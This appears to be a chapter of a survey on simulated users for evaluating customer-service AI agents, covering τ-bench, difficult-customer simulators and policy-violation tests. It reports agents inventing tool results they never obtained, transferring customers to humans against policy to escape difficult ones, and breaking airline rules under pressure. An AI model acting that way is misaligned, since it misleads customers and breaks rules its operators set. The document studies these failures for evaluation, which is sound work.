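*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has to operate a broken phone, whereas the shop's customer only has to talk. The telecom user has 30 tools of its own, half for reading the phone's state and half for changing it.

Suppose a simulated user plays a customer whose mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but it can't see the phone. It asks the user to check for airplane mode. The user calls a tool to check, reports that airplane mode is on, and turns it off when asked. The phone is a small program with its own database, so the language model playing the user doesn't have to make up what the screen shows. This setup is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, in which two players act on one environment and each sees only part of it.

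Barres and colleagues also used a program to generate the tasks. Each small fault comes with separate functions to create it, fix it and check whether it is gone. Combining faults from 15 groups gave 2,285 tasks, and they used 114 of them. They confirmed that each problem stays unsolved until every fix has been applied. The telecom check covers only stated conditions, such as whether the phone has service, so it could miss an unnecessary change to the customer's account.

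They ran the same tasks with no user to find out how much of the difficulty came from working through another person. In these runs, the agent got a written ticket and control of all the tools, including the phone's. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide a user, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Long tasks were hard with or without a user. With a user, both models' success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

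### Counting successes over repeated rollouts

An agent that books the right table once may book the wrong one next time, so both benchmarks repeat each task. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of these n rollouts. Two measures use this number, and a benchmark averages each of them over all its tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

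pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*Pass@k* estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* estimates the chance that all k succeed.

If an agent succeeds in four rollouts out of five, its pass@1 is 4/5, or 0.8. There are five ways to choose four of the rollouts, each leaving one out. Every choice includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only the choice that leaves out the failure contains only successes, so pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2.

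Raising 0.8 to the fourth power would give 0.41 instead. That estimate is too high on average, because chance variation in the measured success rate pushes its fourth power up more than down. The formula for pass^k avoids this bias by averaging over all groups of four rollouts, each of which has a p⁴ chance of containing only successes if the rollouts are independent and the true success rate is p. However, five rollouts of one task can only give a pass^4 of 0, 0.2 or 1, so the figure means little until it is averaged over many tasks.

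Pass@4 suits a programmer who can generate four versions of a program, run the tests and keep the one that works. A booking service can't serve a customer four times and keep the best result. In the example, each customer has about an 80% chance of getting the right table, but the estimated chance that four customers with the same request all get the right one is only 20%. A service with thousands of customers will see those failures every day.

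Pass^k can also distinguish agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^1 of 50%, and so does an agent with an even chance on every task. But the first agent's pass^8 is 50%, while the second's is 0.4%. The first is much easier to manage, because its operator can send the tasks it always fails to a person. GPT-4o was between the two. It completed 61.2% of the shopping tasks on average, with a pass^8 below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been fairly reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

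The figure also depends on how much the simulated user varies. Language models have a *temperature* setting that controls how random their wording is. Yao and colleagues set it to 1 for the user and 0 for the agent, while Barres and colleagues set both to 0. A user that words its request almost identically each time is probably an easier test of consistency.

### Scores since 2024

The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. They are the percentage of tasks completed on a single attempt, averaged over several runs:

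| Agent | Shop | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | 20.0% | 10.8% | |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | 44.2% | 34.7% | |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 61.2% | 35.2% | |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | 74% | 56% | 34% |

Barres and colleagues corrected the older tasks and used a newer model to simulate the customer, so the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is not due to the agent alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the telecom tasks, and o4-mini completed 42%.

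In March 2026, Sierra, the company whose researchers built both earlier versions of the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which further corrects the existing tasks. It also includes *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which adds a banking service where the agent has to search Sierra's collection of 698 documents during the conversation. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the simulated customer speaks, and the agent has to listen and talk at the same time.

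It is hard to say how well the best models of late 2026 perform. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, last updated its τ³-bench ranking in June 2026, when it listed only four models, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro first at 0.729. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University for the original airline tasks, has paused its updates. In December 2025, it removed one type of agent because the examples in that agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

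### When the simulated user makes the mistake

The simulated user causes some of the failures in these scores. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations for errors by the simulated user. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
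| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone tools, which leave the simulated user less to invent. The drop in total errors is large enough to take seriously, but critical errors fell only from six conversations to three, which could easily be chance.

If the simulated customer ruins 12% of conversations, even a flawless agent can complete only 88% of tasks. If those errors occur at random, its pass^4 will be about 60%, and a tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent is unreliable.

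Davidson and colleagues found three common faults in their simulated users. The worst was ending the conversation after the agent had dealt with only one or two of the user's requests. Some users also got stuck in loops, and some invented requests. In one conversation, the user was supposed to find an expensive European restaurant and ask for its address, phone number and area. Instead, it booked a table for three, which it had not been told to do, asked for a cinema, and then kept repeating both requests. Each repetition makes another more likely, because it goes into the history that the model reads before writing its next message.

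These faults got worse as the goals got longer. With an agent called PPTOD, the simulated user completed 47.8% of goals that contained one intent, 13.3% of those with three and 3.5% of those with five. The language model behind this user dates from 2022, and newer ones do much better. They still make similar mistakes, though. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, examined about 50 conversations in which two small models from 2024 played the user, and sorted the failures they found:

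| Fault | Share of failures | How it might look with the Cambridge visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing parts of the goal | 33% | She asks for the train on Sunday and the table on Monday |
| Contradicting the goal | 23% | She accepts a table for four |
| Ending too early or never ending | 21% | She leaves before the agent has booked the train |
| Running out of turns | 12% | She chats about the menu until the limit |
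| Fixing on one part | 11% | She keeps asking for a full restaurant and never mentions the train |

In all of these cases, the final-state check would probably fail the agent, even if it had done exactly what she asked.

One approach is to train the simulated user to complete as many goals as possible. Davidson and colleagues argue against this, because such a user will learn to pass on facts in whatever form the agent handles best. They prefer to match the success rate of human testers, which was 56.9% with PPTOD. Their own simulated user reached only 25.0%, largely because it ended conversations too soon. Matching the human rate is a better target than maximising success, but still a poor one if the simulated user and the people fail for different reasons.

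### Keeping track of the goal

From here on, *goal alignment* means whether the simulated user gave the agent all the information needed to complete the task. Mehri and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include whether the user stays in character. Their method brings back the main advantage of the agenda, a record of what remains to be done.

A language model first splits the goal into small parts. For the visitor, booking a train is an objective and leaving after 09:00 is a requirement. A goal can also contain preferences, facts about the user's character or circumstances, and rules for the user's behavior, such as revealing little about herself.

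After every turn, another language model updates the status of each part. Objectives and requirements start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. They are marked "attempted" when the user asked properly but the agent or the system prevented further progress, so the user isn't blamed for the agent's failure. Character and behaviour start as aligned, and a single slip makes them misaligned for the rest of the conversation.

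The simulated user's next message usually depends on the goal and the conversation so far. Mehri and colleagues also give it the latest list of statuses, which shows that the train is still missing. Repeating the goal before every message helped too, but the full list generally helped more. A tester can use the same list for an *ending check*, in which a program prevents the conversation from closing while any objective is incomplete.

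Updating the list with a large model takes a lot of computation, so Mehri and colleagues trained smaller models to play the user without that step. First, a 70-billion-parameter model played the user in 1,000 conversations, writing out its reasoning about the goal before each message. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate this reasoning and the messages, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. A message earned half a point each for fitting the character, following the behaviour rules, pursuing the objectives, pursuing the requirements, and respecting the preferences.

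The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model show what improved and what didn't. These are from 150 goals that Mehri and colleagues wrote in the style of MultiWOZ, because the original goals had become too easy:

| Part of the goal | Prompt alone | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| Requirements | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| Preferences | 80.9% | 97.8% |
| Character and circumstances | 73.6% | 59.0% |
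| Behaviour rules | 35.0% | 44.0% |
| Average | 72.9% | 80.0% |

The trained user almost always pursued its task, but it was worse at playing the person described. This is a serious drawback for adversarial testing, because a customer's impatience or secrecy is part of the character and the behaviour rules. But on τ-bench's airline tasks, which the training had not included, the same model's score for character rose, and its average rose from 81.8% to 91.2%. Some of the gain may come from learning what the tracker accepts, because the training reward and the final score come from the same tracking method.

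### Rewriting the prompt at every turn

Another way to keep a simulated user on course is to give it fewer decisions to make. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 281 travel-planning tasks for American national parks. GPT-5 plays the traveller, and a program rewrites parts of its prompt before every message.

The program decides when the traveller reveals each requirement, such as a hotel with air conditioning. At every turn, it randomly decides whether to add a new requirement to the prompt and instruct the model to mention it. The probability of adding one is between 0.4 and 0.6 for a slow traveller and between 0.8 and 1.0 for a fast one. The prompt leaves out requirements not yet revealed, so the model can't mention them too soon.

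The program also gives the model the requirements that the agent's latest plan breaks, and the traveller it plays may complain only about those. Half of the travellers are unreliable and often overlook such mistakes. One in five asks the agent to double-check its final plan. Travellers also reveal their requirements at one of three speeds and speak in one of nine styles, from apologetic to aggressive, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 108 kinds of traveller.

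This division of labour, in which a program chooses what to say and a language model chooses the words, resembles the old agenda. It worked as a control, since the travellers took about the same number of turns to reveal everything whichever agent they talked to. But it brings back a little of the policy mismatch found in recorded conversations. The prompt tells the traveller to ignore any question it can't answer from the requirements revealed so far. An agent that sensibly asks about air conditioning may therefore get no answer, and then hear about it two turns later.

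Human reviewers checked 198 of the simulated travellers' messages and found invented facts in 6.1%, mistakes in revealing requirements in 4.0%, and mistakes in checking the agent's plan in 0.5%. These rates are per message, while the much higher error rates for τ-bench are per conversation. At 6.1% per message, a conversation with ten user messages would have a 47% chance of containing at least one invented fact, if the errors were independent.

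### Why simulated users are too cooperative

A simulated user can remember its whole goal and still be too cooperative. Companies train assistant models to answer questions fully, stay polite and help complete tasks, and a model prompted to play a customer keeps many of these habits. It answers every question, volunteers useful details and tends to go along with the agent's suggestions. The set-up also encourages this, because the prompt states the goal clearly and the model loses nothing by waiting or explaining itself again.

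The scores from Mehri and colleagues fit this explanation. On the two sets of τ-bench tasks, the five models they tested with a prompt alone pursued their objectives 94% to 99.6% of the time, but followed their behaviour rules only 37% to 66% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a single slip permanently marks a behaviour rule as broken. The tracker was also least reliable on behaviour rules, agreeing with human reviewers on 72.7% of them compared with 91.1% of objectives. Comparing the same model before and after its assistant training would test the cause more directly.

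Designers expect the problem. The COMPASS prompt, for example, tells the traveller not to be helpful or suggest what the agent should do, and to leave the work to the agent.

A cooperative user helps the agent's score when the agent needs a missing detail, but can hurt it when the agent makes a bad suggestion. In one τ-bench task, a simulated customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent recommended the wrong lamp, and the customer approved it without checking. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers make this mistake too and that a good agent should handle such customers. That is a fair reason to fail the agent, but a customer who objected would also have shown whether the agent could correct its recommendation.

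## Difficult behaviours given to simulated users

The simplest way to make an over-helpful simulated user difficult is to describe the behaviour in its prompt, for example by saying that the customer is impatient. Shim and colleagues compared this with a more elaborate method, in which extra language-model calls add difficult behaviour to an otherwise cooperative customer. The simulated customers ask for services the agent can't provide, go off topic, lose their temper or send incomplete messages.

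### Where the four behaviours come from

Shim and colleagues listed about a dozen kinds of difficult behaviour, drawing on marketing research into how customers treat service staff and on LMSYS and WildChat, two large collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. They dropped physical abuse and anything that takes longer than one conversation, such as revenge on a company, and left out toxic messages on ethical grounds.

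They then grouped the remaining behaviours. Requests for unavailable services come from marketing studies of customers who want things a business doesn't offer or who complain without good reason. The tangential customer combines customers who want a friendly relationship with staff and customers who demand constant attention. Impatience combines verbal abuse after poor service with anger at chatbots. Incomplete messages come from the chat collections, where people often type very little or press send too soon.

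These sources show that such customers exist, but not how common each kind is, so a tester can't average the four results to estimate how well an agent would do with the public. The list also leaves out some ordinary problems, such as a customer who gives the wrong date or changes her mind.

### Adding a behaviour to a cooperative customer

Each simulated user starts as a cooperative user, played by GPT-4.1-mini. A language model tracks which pieces of the goal the user has mentioned, much as in the method of Mehri and colleagues. If the user tries to leave before mentioning every piece, another model call adds the missing ones to the user's last message. A check on ending the conversation also stops the user from saying "please go ahead" and leaving before the agent has made the booking.

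Here is how one message from the visitor to Cambridge might change:

| Behaviour | When it appears | Her message |
|---|---|---|
| None | | "Could you book a table for six on Sunday at 18:30?" |
| Unavailable service | Her goal contains extra wishes from the start | "Could you book a table for six on Sunday at 18:30? We'd like to sit by the window." |
| Tangent | The program adds remarks to her ordinary messages | "Could you book a table for six on Sunday at 18:30? Which college would you visit first?" |
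| Impatience | The agent reports a failure, or still hasn't finished after she has told it everything | "You've had all the details for ages. Six people, Sunday, 18:30. Hurry up!" |
| Incomplete message | The program shortens or cuts off her ordinary messages | "table 6 sun 1830", or "Could you book a table for six on Sun" |

To make the simulated user ask for unavailable services, GPT-4.1-mini uses the descriptions of the agent's tools to generate three extra requests before the conversation that none of the tools can satisfy. These requests must not change or replace any part of the original goal, and they apply only if the agent can fulfil them. In principle, the correct final database state therefore stays the same.

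In practice, the simulated user sometimes makes this unclear. In one conversation that Shim and colleagues published, the customer wants a table for seven, a private dining room and a Beef Wellington ordered in advance, and tells the agent to make the reservation if everything is available. The agent has no tool for checking private rooms or advance orders, so it might reasonably hold off booking. It does much worse, promising more than a dozen times to check, asking her to wait, and never reporting a booking.

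To create a tangent, the program draws a random character from Persona Hub, a large collection of short descriptions of people. GPT-4o-mini writes a factual question, a request for an opinion, an opinion or a plain statement to suit that character. Another model call merges this remark with the customer's ordinary message, so the agent still receives the facts about the booking. GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether the agent responded to the remark. If the agent didn't, the customer complains in her next message.

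This judgement can be unfair. In one published conversation, a customer booking a hotel asks about the highest recorded score in golf. The agent replies that it has no access to golf records, and she complains that it did not answer her question at all. The judge's instructions were to count any apology as a response, so the agent could have avoided the complaint by saying sorry.

An impatient customer becomes more likely to lose her temper each time the agent reports a failure or takes too long. When she does, she insults the agent, threatens it with legal action or bad publicity, or demands that it hurry up. After her first outburst, her ordinary messages become sarcastic. She may also lash out instead of giving an answer the agent needs. In another of the published conversations, the agent offers three cheap Chinese restaurants and asks which one to book, and the customer sends five angry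 messages before choosing.

To produce very short messages, a language model rewrites the customer's words in the style of five real examples from the chat collections. To imitate messages sent too soon, the program cuts the text at a random point. Any facts lost in the cut stay on the list of those the customer still has to give. For example, if her message stops at "Sun", she still has to mention 18:30 later.

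### Results with five agents

Shim and colleagues tested the agents on 89 MultiWOZ scenarios, each with bookings in several domains, and on 157 shopping and airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task four times with each kind of customer, giving 356 conversations per kind on MultiWOZ and 628 on τ-bench. An agent had to pass the final-state check within 30 steps.

| Agent and tasks | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
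|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiWOZ** | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235b | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-30b | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| **τ-bench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
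| Qwen3-235b | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-30b | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Tangents lowered the success rate the most overall, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers across the five agents and both sets of tasks. Qwen3-235b's success rate fell by 20.5 points on MultiWOZ, far more than chance could explain.

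GPT-4.1-mini's scores on MultiWOZ fell much less, by 2.0 to 4.5 points. If the conversations were independent, chance could produce a difference of about four points between two scores this high, so no single fall is strong evidence by itself. But all four scores fell, and they also fell on a larger set in which Shim and colleagues included 143 easier MultiWOZ tasks with bookings in only one domain. The effect is probably real but small. With incomplete messages, which produced the largest fall, 42 conversations failed instead of 26.

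Some scores barely fell, and others rose. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini did almost as well with impatient customers and incomplete messages as with cooperative customers, and Qwen3-30b scored 2.2 points higher when messages were incomplete. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano scored 3.1 points higher when customers were impatient. These gains are small enough to be due to chance.

The pattern was also less consistent in other kinds of work. Shim and colleagues adapted their difficult customers to ColBench, where the agent asks questions and then writes a Python function, and to MINT, where the user comments on the agent's attempts to solve a problem. On ColBench, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 50.3% to between 45.4% and 49.4%. On MINT's general-knowledge questions, it scored 52.3% with cooperative users and between 50.6% and 54.1% with difficult ones. An agent's robustness to a difficult customer in a booking service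 is therefore weak evidence of how it will work with a difficult colleague.

Two behaviours together were harder for agents than one. GPT-4.1-mini completed 76.1% of MultiWOZ tasks when customers combined tangents with incomplete messages, and 33.8% of τ-bench tasks when they combined tangents with impatience. These are its lowest scores on each set of tasks, but Shim and colleagues consider these two pairings the least natural. Somebody in a hurry rarely stops to chat, and somebody who types "table 6 sun" is unlikely to add an unrelated remark. GPT-4.1-mini still had trouble with a more plausible pairing, completing 80.1% of MultiWOZ tasks when impatient customers sent incomplete messages.

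All five models are old, so their scores are useful mainly for the types of failure they reveal and shouldn't be taken as estimates for an agent built in late 2026.

### What went wrong in the conversations

The MultiWOZ agents had to look up how each tool worked. When simulated customers asked for something unavailable, such as a window table, several agents repeatedly looked up instructions they had already loaded. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57 repeated look-ups per conversation, compared with 0.02 with cooperative customers. Llama-3.1-70b's average rose from 1.29 to 1.91. GPT-4.1-nano also repeated look-ups more often, and the share of its conversations that ran out of steps rose from 15% to 26%.

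Qwen3-235b rarely repeated look-ups but invented tool results, writing what a search or booking might have returned without making the call. It did this 0.33 times per conversation with cooperative customers and 1.13 times with customers who wanted unavailable services. Invented results are worse for the customer than repeated look-ups, because she may leave believing she has a table that was never booked.

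Tangents made agents lose track of the task. Over its 356 MultiWOZ conversations, Qwen3-235b failed to make a required booking of any kind 59 times with cooperative customers and 189 times with tangential ones. It also invented about three times as many tool results with tangential customers. GPT-4.1-nano answered the stray remarks poorly, so it drew more complaints than the other agents, and 44% of its conversations ran out of steps. The simulated user's strict judgement of what counts as an answer may have contributed to this, since every complaint takes up another exchange.

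Every agent apologised more to impatient customers. Apologies rose from 3% to 25% of Qwen3-30b's messages on MultiWOZ, and from 16% to 35% of Llama-3.1-70b's. Shim and colleagues argue that the apologies used up steps and provoked more anger, which led to more apologies.

This account fits Llama and the Qwen models better than the others. GPT-4.1-nano apologised in 36% of its messages to impatient customers, the highest share, yet its score didn't fall. GPT-4.1-mini's share of messages with apologies rose from 1% to 14%, a bigger increase than Qwen3-235b's (2% to 12%), but its score fell only 2.0 points, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-235b. Apologies may be partly a sign of a conversation that is already going badly. Running the same tasks again with apologies removed from the agent's replies would show how much harm they do.

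Incomplete messages led agents to invent parameters, the named inputs that a tool accepts. For example, an agent might send a restaurant tool a "party_type" that it doesn't accept. Qwen3-30b made 6.44 such mistakes per MultiWOZ conversation, up from 4.78, and GPT-4.1-mini made 1.05, up from 0.52. On τ-bench, where the agent's prompt contains the full instructions for every tool, these mistakes almost never happened, and incomplete messages reduced most agents' performance less. Putting the instructions in the prompt is therefore a sensible fix to try first, although the two sets of tasks differ in too many other ways to prove that it would work. GPT-4.1-mini also made slightly more of these mistakes with tangential customers, so they aren't specific to incomplete messages.

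### Compared with a plain prompt

Shim and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini customers whose difficult behaviour came only from a description in the prompt. The comparison used two behaviours at a time. These are the results on MultiWOZ:

| Customer's behaviour | Plain prompt | Separate modules |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| Incomplete messages and impatience | 92.4% | 80.1% |
| Incomplete messages and unavailable service | 90.4% | 78.1% |
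| Incomplete messages and tangents | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Impatience and tangents | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| Impatience and unavailable service | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| Tangents and unavailable service | 84.6% | 86.0% |

The separate modules made the biggest difference, 11 or 12 points, whenever messages were incomplete. A language model can easily request a window seat when told to, but it seems less likely to comply when told to write badly or stop mid-word. When customers combined a request for an unavailable service with impatience or tangents, the plain prompt was about as difficult for the agent as the modules. A tester interested only in those customers could probably use the plain prompt, which is cheaper.

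On the first attempt, the customer gave the agent everything it needed in 89.0% to 98.6% of conversations with the plain prompt and in 89.9% to 98.0% with the modules, so missing facts don't explain the gap between the methods.

The modules might lower scores simply by exaggerating difficult behaviour, so Shim and colleagues showed people pairs of conversations and asked which simulated customer's behaviour seemed more realistic. The raters preferred the modules about 70% of the time, with 83.3% for impatience and 66.7% for tangents. This suggests that the modules make simulated customers more difficult without making them less realistic, but the raters were choosing between two programs and had no human customer to compare them with.

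### Training an agent on difficult customers

Companies often train a small model on examples of their own tasks because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues collected 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and cooperative customers, and trained three small models to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's side. Before training, these models mostly completed less than 4% of tasks. Afterwards, they completed more than 90% with cooperative customers.

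The agents were much less reliable with difficult simulated customers than with cooperative ones. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 91.6% of tasks with cooperative customers but only 61.2% when customers asked for unavailable services. It had learned to make almost no repeated look-ups with cooperative customers (0.07 per conversation), but it made 1.86 per conversation when customers asked for unavailable services. Testing it only with cooperative customers would not have revealed these problems.

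Shim and colleagues then trained the same model on mixtures that included difficult customers, keeping the total at 1,308 conversations:

| Customer in the test | Cooperative training only | Equal mix of difficult customers | More incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| Unavailable service | 61.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Tangents | 83.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
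| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.6% |

In the equal mix, 40% of the conversations had cooperative customers, and each kind of difficult customer appeared in 15%. The average score rose from 78.8% to 86.9%, and the model did no worse with cooperative customers. Three quarters of the gain came from the two behaviours that had lowered its score most, unavailable services and incomplete messages. Doubling the share of incomplete messages to 30% raised the score for that behaviour by another 3.9 points but slightly lowered three of the other scores, so the average hardly changed.

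The same simulator produced the training conversations and the test customers, so the model may have learned its particular way of being difficult, such as the phrases it uses in requests for something extra. Testing the trained model on a different simulator, or on people, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### Reruns, step limits and transfers

Some of the test's rules also affected the scores. Shim and colleagues reran any conversation that failed the goal-alignment check until it passed, so that an agent wouldn't be blamed for something the customer never said. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, 37 (3.0%) failed the check, and about half of those failures were mistakes by the language model doing the checking, such as not connecting "Wi-Fi" with "internet".

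Another ten conversations failed because the customer had a backup plan she didn't need. A traveller might want the next day's flight if her first choice is unavailable. If the agent books her first choice, she has no reason to mention the other, so the program counts the conversation as incomplete, discards it and runs it again, even though it was going well. At ten in 1,230 the effect is negligible, but reruns were more common with some pairs of behaviours. With impatient customers who wanted unavailable services, about one in ten MultiWOZ conversations failed the check on the first attempt. Reporting first-attempt scores alongside the final ones would let readers judge whether the reruns matter.

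The check also doesn't account for when the customer gives a fact, so a late fact passes even if the agent needed it at the start. In one of the published airline conversations, the customer argues with the agent at length and mentions her user ID only near the end.

The 30-step limit has a larger effect. Difficult customers take up more steps, so an agent heading towards the right booking can fail because it runs out of steps. Shim and colleagues tested this by raising the limit to 50 steps for the two weakest agents on MultiWOZ. A large gap between cooperative and difficult customers remained, so they concluded that the limit didn't explain it.

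With 50 steps, Qwen3-30b scored 13.2 points lower with tangential customers than with cooperative ones, down from a gap of 21.1 points. With incomplete messages, the gap fell from 22.2 points to 13.5. More than a third of each original gap therefore seems to come from running out of steps. Counting slowness as failure is defensible, since a customer may well give up on a slow agent, but reports should separate it from wrong bookings.

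The results with the longer limit also suggest that these scores are noisy. GPT-4.1-nano's score with impatient customers fell from 26.7% to 19.4% when it had more steps. Extra steps shouldn't make an agent worse, so much of that fall is probably chance. The lower score removes the apparent benefit of impatience in the original results.

Shim and colleagues removed the tool that transfers a τ-bench customer to a human, because they had found that agents used it to get rid of difficult customers. They also removed the eight tasks in which a transfer is the correct outcome. In an earlier experiment with 240 conversations per kind of customer, GPT-4.1-mini made 17 transfers with cooperative customers, 58 with those who wanted unavailable services and 87 with impatient ones.

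Removing the transfer tool forces the agent to deal with the customer, which makes its other failures easier to see. But it also hides unnecessary transfers, which would cost a real company money by taking up employees' time. The success rates in the main table are therefore for agents that could not transfer the customer to an employee. A company that offers transfers should leave the tool in and count how often the agent misuses it.

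### Difficult customers and newer agents

Current models still transfer customers unnecessarily. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 132 customer-service scenarios with written policies. In one scenario, the agent had to restore a customer's service and close the case. Seventeen models restored the service correctly but then transferred the customer to a manager, which the policy didn't allow.

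Each case has several versions of the customer, who all start from the same opening question and the same first reply by the agent. One doubts herself, for example, and another keeps asking for reasons. Averaged over the 20 models, the success rate varied by 9.0 points between the easiest and hardest customers. GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of cases with self-doubting customers and 72.0% with those who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues singled out this gap as striking, so it isn't typical. They traced important failures to the end of the conversation, where customers left before the agent had finished or asked questions that led it to transfer them unnecessarily.

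None of these customers was especially rude. Asking for reasons is reasonable, but one of the strongest available models scored more than 22 points lower with a customer who asked for them. Each customer combines several traits, though, so the gap can't be attributed to the questions alone.

Newer agents may also have different weak points. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested 2026 models with the behaviours from Shim and colleagues and found that many of them lowered performance only slightly or not at all. However, requests for unavailable services still cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on MultiWOZ from 94.0% to 65.2%.

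*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 tasks in ten domains, with simulated customers who may be annoyed, anxious, disappointed or relieved. Customers can also end the conversation if they lose patience with the agent, which then fails the task even if it might have completed it eventually. Needless questions can therefore make an agent fail, whereas a check of the final state alone would not penalise them.

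The results depended heavily on which model played the customer. With GLM-5.2 in that role, the best agent completed 78.6% of tasks on average and succeeded in all three attempts on 66.5%. With an older Qwen3 model as the customer, the best agent's scores were 55.9% and 32.2%. Different agents came first in the two tests, so part of the gap could come from the agents. The scores also don't separate the effect of emotion from the difficulty of the tasks, which need an average of 6.5 tool calls.

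### Customers who want what the policy forbids

One of the impatient customers that Shim and colleagues simulated wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that doesn't qualify for a refund. The agent refuses, and also turns down her requests for a voucher, then half her money, then 10% of it, and eventually bonus miles. Although she is only persistent, the conversation is close to a test with a rule-breaking user, in which a good agent has to disappoint the customer.

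Nakash and colleagues built such a test from τ-bench. They ran an agent that ignored the airline's policy and compared its actions with the correct ones. After checking the differences by hand, they had 20 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before taking sensitive actions, and changed 30 ordinary tasks so that the agent could break this rule.

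An agent that cancels the wrong flight fails an ordinary τ-bench task, even though it hasn't given a dishonest customer what she wanted. Nakash and colleagues therefore changed the scoring too, counting a violation only when the agent carried out the specific forbidden action.

GPT-4o broke the airline's policy in 42.5% of conversations with τ-bench's usual kind of simulated user, who simply asks for something the policy forbids. The rate was 70.0% when the simulated user had planned around the policy. A dishonest customer can also contact the company again, so the right measure here is pass@k, the chance of at least one violation in k attempts. For three attempts, it was 57.5% with the usual user and 83.8% with the one who had a plan.

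An ordinary simulated user can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. Plain requests still worked more than four times in ten, which matters because a customer needs no skill to make one. The shop's identity rule was easier to follow. GPT-4o broke it in 6.7% of conversations with the planning customer, but a Qwen2.5 model broke it in 46.7%. The simple defences that Nakash and colleagues tried helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. These agents date from 2024 and early 2025, so current rates may be very different.

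The simulated user can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) measures how often agents change a customer's records before verifying the customer's identity. In one setting, changing the simulated user lowered a Qwen model's rate from 32.0% to 10.4%. With the new user, written procedures that had seemed to reduce violations made no clear difference. An agent can break this rule only if the conversation reaches a record change, which depends partly on how the customer behaves. Violation rates from tests with different simulated users are therefore not comparable.

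Nakash and colleagues left out requests that the agent should have granted, because they were measuring security. An agent that refused everyone would therefore get a perfect score, but it would be useless to the airline. A fairer test would pair each rule-breaking user with an honest one who makes nearly the same request. For example, the Cambridge visitor could ask for a refund on a refundable ticket in one conversation and a non-refundable ticket in another, and the agent would pass only if it refunded just the first.

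## Setting how hard the simulated user pushes

When the Cambridge restaurant has no table by the window, the visitor might sigh, complain or threaten to sue. An agent that copes with a sigh may not cope with a threat, so testers want to control the simulated user's *intensity*, meaning how strongly it shows a difficult trait or pushes against the agent. With a good scale, a tester could raise the intensity step by step and compare agents by the level at which they start to fail. Some researchers set the intensity by describing it in the simulated user's prompt, while others change the numbers inside the language model that plays the user.

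### Three levels written into the prompt

*SAGE* (Shi, Gao et al., 2026) tested 27 language models as customer-service agents in six areas: online shop refunds, parcel deliveries, phone packages, property services, airline refunds and online courses.

A company's procedure for such work is usually a long text full of conditions. Shi and colleagues turned each procedure into a *directed graph*, a set of steps with one-way arrows between them. At each decision, the answer determines which arrow to follow. Some answers, such as whether the customer has a contract, come from the company's records. The agent has to work out others, such as what the customer wants and whether she is calm, from the conversation.

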